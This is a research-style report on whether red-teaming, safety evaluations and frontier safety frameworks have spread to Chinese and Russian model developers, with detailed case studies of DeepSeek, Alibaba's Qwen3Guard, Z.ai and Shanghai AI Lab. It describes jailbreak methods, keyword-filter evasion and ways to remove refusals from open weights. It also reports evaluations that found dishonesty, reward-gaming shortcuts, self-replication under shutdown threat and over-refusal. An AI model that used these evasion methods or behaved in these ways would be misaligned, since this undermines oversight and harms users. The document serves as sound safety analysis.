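# Have AI safety techniques spread to Chinese and Russian model developers?

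## What would it mean for safety techniques to spread to Chinese and Russian developers?

AI safety techniques are methods developers use to find and measure dangerous behaviour in their models and decide what to do about it. For general-purpose language models, such as those behind chatbots, the main ones are red-teaming, safety evaluations, interpretability and responsible scaling. Laboratories and institutes in the United States and Britain did most of the early work on all four. China and Russia have their own frontier developers, the companies that train each country's most capable general-purpose models, and both governments want to replace foreign chips, software and models with domestic ones. The techniques may still have reached these companies, in full, in part or in name only.

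### The four techniques

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a model to find harmful behaviour before others do. For example, a tester who asks for a nerve agent recipe and is refused might try again by hiding the request in a short story or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. A trick that works is called a jailbreak. The developer can use successful attacks in training so that the next version refuses them. DeepMind and Anthropic published two of the first large studies of red-teaming on language models in 2022. DeepMind used one model to write attacks on another, while Anthropic paid people to write them by hand.

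A safety evaluation gives every model the same tasks and scores the results so that models can be compared. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give real help with severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Misalignment evaluations test whether a model deceives, resists control or pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Both kinds took shape around 2023, when the American group now called METR tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Content-safety tests, which check for illegal, offensive or politically forbidden outputs, are much older and more common. A developer can run thousands of them without learning anything about frontier risk, which is the risk of severe, large-scale harm through misuse or loss of control.

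Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A running model holds long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Researchers record these numbers and look for patterns that appear when the model processes a certain concept, such as deception or a particular city. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This produces a partial map of the model and sometimes a monitor that flags worrying patterns. The approach was developed at Google, OpenAI and later Anthropic. It requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders have whenever the model's parameters are public. A foreign university's study of a Chinese model is therefore not evidence of whether the company that built it uses these techniques.

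Responsible scaling, unlike the other techniques, is a decision rule. A developer writes a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and the first policy to September of that year. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, requires extra protection once a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies. Nine set out conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight for stopping development. The twelve included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese or Russian company.

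### The developers

The United States has three leading developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes China's developers as a rotating cast of dozens. Eight of these Chinese developers and two Russian companies account for most of what outsiders know about safety practice in China and Russia.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
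| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University |
| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud group |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Beijing start-up |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seed | Company behind Douyin and TikTok |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan | Owner of the messaging service WeChat |
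| Baidu | China | Ernie | Search company |
| MiniMax | China | M series | Shanghai start-up |
| Sber | Russia | GigaChat | State-controlled bank, the country's largest |
| Yandex | Russia | YandexGPT, Alice AI | Search company |

How close these companies are to the frontier matters for safety because a weak model has few dangerous capabilities to test for. For China, the size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds a smaller gap. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier.

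Five days later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported much worse results for China. On another index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, no Chinese model was left in the top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and trailed the leader by 18 points, up from four in January. Huxiu attributes part of the change to a new version of the test, which gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions, and part to a quick run of American releases. The first factor fits an older pattern in *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks that puts models with public parameters four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model, knowingly or not, to questions they have seen, so the private figures are probably more reliable.

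The best Chinese models are only a short way behind in cyberattacks, the skill that most worries governments at present. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, from October, performed about as well as Anthropic's, from June, on three simulated networks. Overall, the best Chinese models seem to be three to ten months behind the frontier, which is close enough that tests designed for frontier models could find dangerous capabilities in them.

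Russia is further behind, but the gap is harder to measure because most of the figures come from Sber itself. The bank presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 as a model that can plan and carry out a task alone for several hours, according to CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026). A month earlier, Dmitry Solntsev, one of the bank's regional heads, said GigaChat was about a month behind the latest DeepSeek, according to Век's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026). That estimate looks generous given Sber's own results for its previous flagship. The model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports an average of 60.1, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a December 2025 model that DeepSeek had already followed with a V4 series. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, GigaChat scored 13 against DeepSeek's 29.

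### Open weights

Most of the companies in the table publish at least some open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. DeepSeek and Alibaba built their international following by releasing open-weight models, and Baidu, once committed to closed models, has since released the weights of some flagship models too, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts. Sber offers GigaChat 4 under the permissive MIT licence.

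Safeguards are weaker when users can download a model's weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen requests, block certain answers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model without these controls. The refusal behaviour that the developer trained into the parameters remains, but a user can remove it by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies, or by finding and deleting the internal pattern that drives refusals. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) noted that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. AISI adds that nobody can recall the copies.

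Leaving material on hacking out of the training data lasts longer than some other safety measures, because a user then has to teach the model the missing skill, which takes more effort than unlocking one it already has. A developer can also stage the release, first offering the model through controlled access and publishing the weights later, after safety work. Until then, it can still withdraw or change the model. Testing before release matters more for a company that plans to publish its weights than for one that keeps them, because no later correction will reach every published copy.

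### Four levels of adoption

"Adopting" a safety technique can mean anything from reading a paper about it to cancelling a product because of it. A technique can be known, used, disclosed, or binding on release decisions, and it helps to separate these four levels. One example of a technique is a cyberattack evaluation of the kind AISI runs, in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network step by step.

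At the first level, a developer's engineers have read how such a test works and may cite it in their own papers, but nothing about their models changes.

Developers are using the technique once they build or borrow the simulated network and test an unreleased model on it. Outsiders normally see none of this work, and its quality varies enormously. A model that gets one attempt and no tools will score far below what a determined attacker could get out of it, so seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a promise to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

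Disclosure happens when the developer publishes the result in the model card, the document released with a model to describe it. A score alone is useful, but it is much more useful when the developer also reports the method, the number of attempts and the tools, because others can then repeat the test.

An evaluation is binding if a bad result can delay the release. This means that someone set a limit beforehand, someone has the authority to block the release, and a bad score would have delayed the launch. The last condition matters most, but it is also the hardest to observe.

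Developers don't have to reach the levels in order. A company could disclose a test whose results don't oblige anyone to act, or it could publish nothing about a state examination it submitted to, even if that examination could block its product.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell the upper two levels apart. The company opened the model to paying users on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It said it had removed cyber-related data from the training material and that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described the launch post as an unusually frank account of how a company measured and then reduced a dangerous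 skill. This is clearly disclosure, but it is less clear whether it was binding. Concern about cyberattacks plainly changed the product, and the stated aim sounds like a rule, but the weights came out on the promised date, and nobody outside Moonshot knows what score would have led the company to withhold them.

### How a technique travels

Safety techniques can spread most easily through published papers, and there is good evidence that developers use ideas from papers published abroad. Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra combines a memory-saving design that DeepSeek published in 2024 with another from researchers at MIT and Nvidia. If Russian developers can adopt foreign engineering ideas within a couple of years, they can also learn from papers on red-teaming, so any gap in safety practice is unlikely to be due to ignorance of the techniques.

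Open-source tools spare a developer the work of building the test. AISI, for example, gives away Inspect, the software it uses for its own evaluations. Voluntary commitments rely on reputation. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, promised at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frontier safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Standards can turn a foreign idea into a domestic requirement. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has reached version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the September 2026 briefings of Concordia AI (2026), an organisation that follows AI safety in China.

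Unlike the other routes, reusing weights can give a developer safe behaviour without the knowledge of how to produce it. Many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama, the open-weight family of the American company Meta, as Stanford HAI describes. A developer that starts from someone else's weights may inherit refusals it never trained. Something similar can happen in distillation, where one model is trained on another's outputs. A well-behaved model is therefore weak evidence that its developer has adopted any safety techniques.

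People also spread techniques when they change employers, return from study abroad or meet at conferences. In the summer of 2026, Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai brought together the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Meetings like this mostly spread knowledge. Developers still need staff and computing time to use a test, and it becomes binding only if a manager, regulator or customer requires it.

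### What silence and promises prove

Sber's model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra covers the model's architecture, its training stages and dozens of benchmark scores, but it reports no safety tests. Sber may have run some anyway. Companies write these cards for engineers who want to install the model, and they may withhold safety results because the numbers are embarrassing, because details would help attackers, or because they gave them to a regulator or a corporate client instead.

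How strongly a missing result suggests that a developer didn't run a test depends on how often developers publish the tests they run. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company ran a cyberattack evaluation. If companies that run one report it 90% of the time, a model card that doesn't mention one lowers the probability to about 9%. If they report it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 44%. A missing result is therefore stronger evidence that a company didn't run the test if the company or its direct competitors usually publish safety results than if the company has never published any.

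Independent tests supply only part of the missing information. When Moonshot launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, the British and American institutes measured its hacking ability themselves. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model well below the latest frontier models. This establishes what Kimi K3 could do, but no outside test can show whether Moonshot had run a similar one before the launch.

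A published policy is weak evidence that a developer has adopted safety practices. At least eight of the twenty companies that promised to write one in the Seoul commitments had not published it by December 2025. The existing policies also leave companies considerable discretion. xAI's describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and all twelve companies with published policies reserve the right to revise them. A policy also remains untested until a model crosses one of its thresholds at a time when following the policy would be commercially inconvenient. Better evidence would be a delayed launch, a model that a company withdrew or altered after a test, or a report from an outside auditor with access to the internal results.

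## How do Chinese developers red-team their models?

Judging by what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published, Chinese developers mainly test their models with large, fixed collections of harmful prompts, then add a filter to catch what gets through. Most of the prompts concern content safety. The companies also make some claims about frontier risk, but give much less detail.

### DeepSeek's attacks on R1

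DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The company released R1 in January 2025 and published a safety report that September with its *Nature* paper on the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes the filter around the company's chatbot. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether the answer breaks any of eleven safety rules. The system can then withdraw the answer. The rules include warnings about jailbreaks such as role-play and leading questions. They forbid advice on making weapons or hacking, but also profanity, lottery predictions and instructions for getting around network restrictions. An attacker who avoids the keywords never triggers V3's check.

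DeepSeek tested its models with and without this filter. Its researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, including terrorism, drugs, privacy and academic integrity, and translated them into English, for 1,120 in total. They also assembled 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request, and combined them with the questions at random. DeepSeek used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label every answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. It compared a sample of these labels with human judgments and reports over 95% agreement.

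| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
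| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |

R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any of the American models when it ran with the filter, but did far worse than every other model in the table without it. People who download the weights get R1 without the filter. DeepSeek acknowledges the problem and advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build a similar filter. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), an outside evaluation, also found that DeepSeek's models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks.

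DeepSeek also used six public benchmarks, which show clear foreign influence. One consists of attacks that Anthropic collected while red-teaming in 2022. American researchers created another, HarmBench, as a standard test for automated red-teaming. R1 scored 89 out of 100 on HarmBench with the filter and 35 without it. DeepSeek attributes the low score to copyright, because R1 readily wrote out song lyrics when asked. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since R1 without the filter also gave unsafe answers to 29% of DeepSeek's own questions about illegal and criminal behaviour.

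The company translated its questions into 50 languages for a further test. R1 scored 85.9% with the filter and 74.2% without it, against 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scoring favours cautious systems because a refusal earns four points out of five. A chatbot that refused every question would score 80%.

All these attacks are static. Each template is tried only once, while a human attacker who meets a refusal can keep rephrasing the request. DeepSeek's safety report doesn't mention any outside red team. OpenAI has brought in outsiders to attack its frontier models since 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and has described the results in several of its system cards.

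DeepSeek did at least some of its published testing after it released R1. The company took most of its benchmark scores from an independent leaderboard in April 2025, about three months after the release. It may have run earlier tests as well, but the report doesn't describe a result that delayed or changed the launch. DeepSeek has disclosed red-teaming methods and numbers that others can check, but there is no evidence that the release depended on the results.

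### How Alibaba built a guard model

Alibaba has published Qwen3Guard, a guard model that anyone can download. A guard model is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and labels the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard comes in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Alibaba made and used it.

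They listed nine kinds of harm: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and jailbreaks. For each kind, they collected a few example prompts and had language models write many more. To get variety, they told the models to include particular words, such as the names of different explosives. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

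Alibaba's finished chat models rarely produce harmful answers, so the team got them from base models, which have not yet been trained to be well-behaved assistants. The team labeled each example by a vote among several Qwen models. The final collection had more than 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese, 22% in English and 5% in Russian.

Many cases are debatable, so Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. To find such cases, the researchers divided the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient guard on each half. Each pair labelled the half it had not seen, and they marked an example as controversial when its two guards disagreed. A company that uses Qwen3Guard can choose whether to block these cases.

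Qwen3Guard is useful for red-teaming because developers can use it to train models against successful attacks. Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection by American researchers, and had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer each one eight times. They dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the model could learn little from them. Then they trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tried out answers and learned to favour those that Qwen3Guard scored highly.

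In the first attempt, the researchers scored the model only on safety, and it learned to refuse nearly everything. In the mode without a written chain of thought, its safety rate reached 100%, but its refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%. The researchers then changed the score to also reward helpfulness and penalise refusals. With the new score, the safety rate rose from 65% to 98%, and the model refused only 5% of requests. These safety rates come from WildGuard, an American guard model. A second judge, one of Alibaba's own large models, gave lower safety rates, rising from 48% to 87%. The gain is large on either measure, but the final level of safety is uncertain.

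A second version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. To train it, the researchers had to find where each harmful answer turns harmful. They cut the answer off after each token (a word or part of a word) and had several models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a separate judge also found the text so far unsafe, they marked that token as a possible turning point. They used the first such token in each answer. In tests on finished answers without a chain of thought, the guard first flagged a problem in the same sentence as human readers in about 86% of cases. Chains of thought were harder, and the guard caught unsafe content in them within the first 128 tokens about two thirds of the time.

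### What Alibaba borrowed and what it added

Much of this work builds on foreign research. The report lists WildGuard, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma as existing guard models to improve on, and it uses HarmBench and an OpenAI moderation dataset as tests. It also cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, among earlier attempts to judge text token by token. But the idea of a controversial label comes from ShieldLM, an earlier Chinese guard model, and two of the test sets come from Peking University.

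Alibaba's own addition is clearest in politics. The report defines politically sensitive topics fairly narrowly, as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public. The team tested guards on this category with 1,412 in-house prompts in Chinese, scoring them by F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. Llama Guard 3 scored 20 and the best foreign-designed guard 48, while the largest Qwen3Guard scored 89 in its strict setting. These figures show why a Chinese company could not simply install Llama Guard, which would miss most of what Alibaba counts as politically harmful. They don't show that Qwen3Guard is a better guard in general, because Alibaba had the advantage of writing both the policy and the test.

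*Kelp* (2025), which presents a competing guard that also works while a model is writing, includes a comparison with Qwen3Guard, even though Qwen3Guard had come out only a day before the paper's submission deadline. The paper reports that Kelp beat Qwen3Guard's live version in most cases.

Alibaba has published a guard model, which is different from publishing the results of attacks on its flagship. It demonstrated both uses of the guard on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the report doesn't state whether the company's largest models went through the same training. The team did not have people try to break the guard, but warns that users may get past it by paraphrasing or disguising a request. For this kind of hardening, Alibaba has reached the levels of use and disclosure, but the report contains no rule for holding back a model that does poorly.

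### Z.ai's reports and survey answers

Z.ai discloses less in its technical reports. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports results on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese on subjects such as ethics, mental health, privacy and illegal activities. The model scored 89.9, about the same as Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This is a safety evaluation but hardly red-teaming, because a model that can pick the responsible answer from a list may still give an irresponsible answer to an open question, especially one that contains a jailbreak.

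*GLM-5* (2026), the report on the company's next major version, lists three goals for the last main round of reinforcement learning: correct answers, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks such as writing or translation. It does not include refusing harmful requests among these goals. The report lists CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, among its coding benchmarks and presents the model's higher score as an improvement.

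Z.ai claimed to do much more when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, surveyed developers in 2025. The company said that it had released the same version of its flagship model that it had tested, and that before release it had fine-tuned the model for dangerous tasks to see how harmful it could become. From the survey's list of subjects, Z.ai selected biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics, but not deceptive alignment or autonomy.

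This test is demanding, and it is sensible for a company that publishes weights because any user can fine-tune the model in the same way. OpenAI and xAI said they had not done it. OpenAI said it instead tests versions without refusal training, which it considers appropriate for models whose weights it does not release. Z.ai also claimed to have a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, while neither American company had such a policy.

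These answers warrant caution because Z.ai gave no scores or methods and declined to describe its safety teams, citing confidentiality. It also said its safety framework was published, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that it had no published framework. The fine-tuning tests may well have taken place, but the only evidence for them is the company's word. They therefore belong at the level of use, while the SafetyBench score is disclosed.

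Unlike the 2025 survey answers, the 2026 index covers testing by outsiders. Three of the six indicators in its risk assessment category concern outside scrutiny: independent review of a company's evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek received an F in this category, as did the French company Mistral. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. The index lists strong external testing among OpenAI's strengths, and bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks among Meta's. It lists neither practice among the strengths of the Chinese companies.

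A company that received an F may still test its models, since the grade also covers dangerous-capability evaluations and the panel relied on public documents and survey answers. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to return the survey that year, so DeepSeek and Alibaba may have lost marks for work they kept private. Still, the grade is consistent with the companies' own publications, in which their staff or their models nearly always carry out the attacks.

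### Content safety or frontier risk?

The published tests touch on dangerous subjects. DeepSeek's questions include cybercrime and terrorism, its filter rules mention controlled biochemicals, and Qwen3Guard's categories include weapons and hacking. But the tests measure whether an answer looks harmful, so a vague or useless description of a weapon can fail in the same way as instructions that would work. A single score can also combine frontier risks with very different harms. For example, R1 lost points on HarmBench for reproducing the song "What a Wonderful World".

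Chinese rules help to explain this emphasis, because they require companies that offer public chatbots to keep banks of test questions on forbidden content. Developers would therefore need large collections of prompts even if they had never read a foreign paper on red-teaming. No similar pressure explains Z.ai's claim to have fine-tuned its model for biological and chemical tasks, which makes the claim more interesting and the lack of results more unfortunate.

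Moonshot has publicly gone further on one frontier risk by removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That disclosure describes hardening, but not who red-teamed the model or how. The evidence from these four companies can't be extended to ByteDance, MiniMax, Tencent or Baidu, which the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade.

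## Do Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities and misalignment?

Chinese research institutes test for both dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and publish detailed results. Chinese companies publish much less. Some report how good their models are at hacking, and a few describe models that cheated during training, but companies as a whole seem to have published almost nothing on biological weapons, deception or loss of control.

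The best-documented tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. Its two reports, from July 2025 and February 2026, cover models from seven of the eight main Chinese developers, all except Baidu. The lab can download open-weight models and use the others online as any customer can, so its results don't show whether the companies test their own models.

### Shanghai AI Lab's framework

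The lab bases its tests on a framework it wrote with Concordia AI in 2025. It judges each risk by looking at three things together: where the model runs and who oversees it (the deployment environment); who or what could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or the model itself (the threat source); and the skill that makes the harm possible (the enabling capability).

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab's first report, applies this to hacking. The environment might be a set of anonymous rented servers or a network of more than 50 hijacked computers. The threat source might be a criminal who wants to attack more targets at lower cost, or a state going after a few well-defended ones. The capability includes knowledge of computer security, coding, planning and tool use. A model with the same skills poses more risk when the attacker is well equipped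 and nobody is watching.

The framework then sets red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings tied to concrete scenarios that could lead to such outcomes. These lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should stop developing or deploying a red-zone model until the risk has come down.

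This is close to the frontier safety frameworks of American companies. The main difference is that the Shanghai lab doesn't control the models it tests. It could put a DeepSeek model in the red zone, but only DeepSeek or the government could stop the release.

The two organisations published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. That November, Concordia AI and Z.ai added a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that testers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by fine-tuning it, as well as how the model behaves as released. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of measured skill than a closed one.

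### The lab's results

The lab tested 18 models for the first report, eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba and the rest from American companies and Mistral. None reached the red zone. The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, and updates five of the seven risk areas.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
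|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 more complex attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer models, and a training method to counter manipulation |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Dishonesty caused by small amounts of bad training data |
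| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that learn unsafe habits from their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Copying under the threat of being shut down |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No update |

The lab's first cyberattack test used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles. In each one, the model controls a computer with hacking tools and internet access, and must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It can try commands, read the results and adjust its plan. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1, had the highest score, solving 25% of the puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models each solved 22.5%, one puzzle fewer. The smallest Llama and Qwen models solved none.

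Reasoning helped a great deal. Qwen3-32B solved 5% of the puzzles when it answered directly and 17.5% when it first wrote out a chain of thought. But the models rarely recovered from mistakes. They could submit three answers per puzzle, and 83 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. The fastest human team had finished all but two of the solved puzzles within 11 minutes, and those two took 42 and 132 minutes.

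These scores probably understate what the models could do. The lab ran each puzzle only once and cut the model off after 30 messages, whereas a real attacker could keep trying for days. These limits weaken its finding that no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The finding also applies only to models available by early July 2025.

The result on biological and chemical weapons is more worrying. The lab tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, how much they knew about dangerous substances, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. It couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and wrote that firmer conclusions would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen. Two months earlier, Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 and switched on stronger safeguards in response. There is no public sign that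 DeepSeek or Alibaba changed anything after the Shanghai report.

In the second report, which looked more closely at misalignment, Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects when as little as 1–5% of its training data was misleading. Reducing the share of bad examples made the model only slightly more honest. They also found that agents that keep notes on past tasks and build their own tools can learn and reuse unsafe shortcuts that earn good scores. Reminding these agents to be careful gave only superficial protection.

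Other results were more encouraging. A training method reduced opinion shifts from manipulation by up to 62% without making the models less capable. Agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, didn't seem to become less safe. The lab also had one model attack a system while another repaired it, and found that this improved the repairs. However, the lab's summary table no longer gives a zone for each test, so it's hard to tell whether the newer models moved closer to a red line.

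### Borrowed and new tests

Much of this work builds on foreign research. The lab runs its hacking puzzles in Inspect, the British institute's free software, and CyBench comes from researchers at Stanford University. The lab cites Google for the distinction between AI that helps a human attacker and AI that attacks alone. The experiments on bad training data follow up on emergent misalignment, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues first described in early 2025. When they fine-tuned models to write insecure code, the models also began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

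The lab has added its own tests, most notably for autonomous cyberattacks. It argued that existing tests covered the steps of an attack separately and ignored the defences a real attacker would meet, so it built a benchmark that covers an attack from scouting the network to writing the attack code and evading detection. Liu and colleagues expanded this benchmark, now called PACEbench, to 32 environments. They also added a new test of self-replication under the threat of shutdown.

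*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a frontier-risk test suite from several Beijing institutes, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A state-backed tester added deception and loss of control to its own benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI also monitors released models itself. Chinese researchers, then, are clearly using dangerous-capability and misalignment evaluations and publishing the results.

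### GLM-5.3's cyber scores

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model card highlights two improvements over the previous version: better coding and "Emergent Cyber Capability", which Z.ai says "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole gain came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on tasks and feedback.

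The card gives results on three hacking benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (1,507 tasks) | Finding flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym (869 tasks, six hours each) | Turning flaws into working attacks | 39 solved | 130 solved | 293 solved |
| ExploitBench (41 tasks) | How many attack capabilities a model achieves | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

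GLM-5.3 leads the comparison at finding flaws, but the best American models are still far ahead at exploiting them. Exploitation matters more for safety because an attacker needs a working attack, while a defender can use a list of flaws alone. GLM-5.3 also improved most at exploiting flaws, more than doubling its predecessor's scores.

Z.ai ran these tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model read files, write code and run commands, which developers can connect to other companies' models. Z.ai also used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, to mark the answers on a separate test, Humanity's Last Exam. A leading Chinese company thus uses American products to measure its models, but that doesn't make the tests safety evaluations.

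The set-up is more demanding than the Shanghai lab's was in 2025. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 at its highest reasoning effort, with unlimited time on CyberGym and up to 300 rounds of interaction on ExploitBench. A company that wants a high score has a strong incentive to bring out a model's full abilities, so the card may be a better guide to what GLM-5.3 can do than a low-effort safety test would be.

The ExploitGym result is harder to interpret. Z.ai adjusted the time limits for how fast each model produces text, at 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could do almost three times as much work before time ran out. This is reasonable for comparing products, since customers care about speed, but less useful for measuring danger, because an attacker can usually wait. GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, so it might have solved more with a longer limit.

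Z.ai's model card presents GLM-5.3's cyber results as a selling point rather than a safety finding. It lists them alongside coding results and compares them with competitors' scores, treating higher scores as better. The card has no safety section. It sets no level at which the model would be too dangerous to release, and it doesn't report how often GLM-5.3 refuses to help with an attack or how it performs after someone has fine-tuned it to comply.

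Still, the same capability seems to have worried Z.ai, which delayed releasing the weights because of the potential for misuse. Tse and colleagues, who include three Z.ai employees, write that the company released them only after completing safety evaluations. They don't give the results, so users can't learn what Z.ai concluded about the risk, even though they can find out how well GLM-5.3 writes attacks.

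The card also includes PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI agent can train other models. GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai presents this only as another sign of progress, but the same skill is relevant to uncontrolled AI research, which the Shanghai lab counts among its seven risk areas.

### How other companies compare

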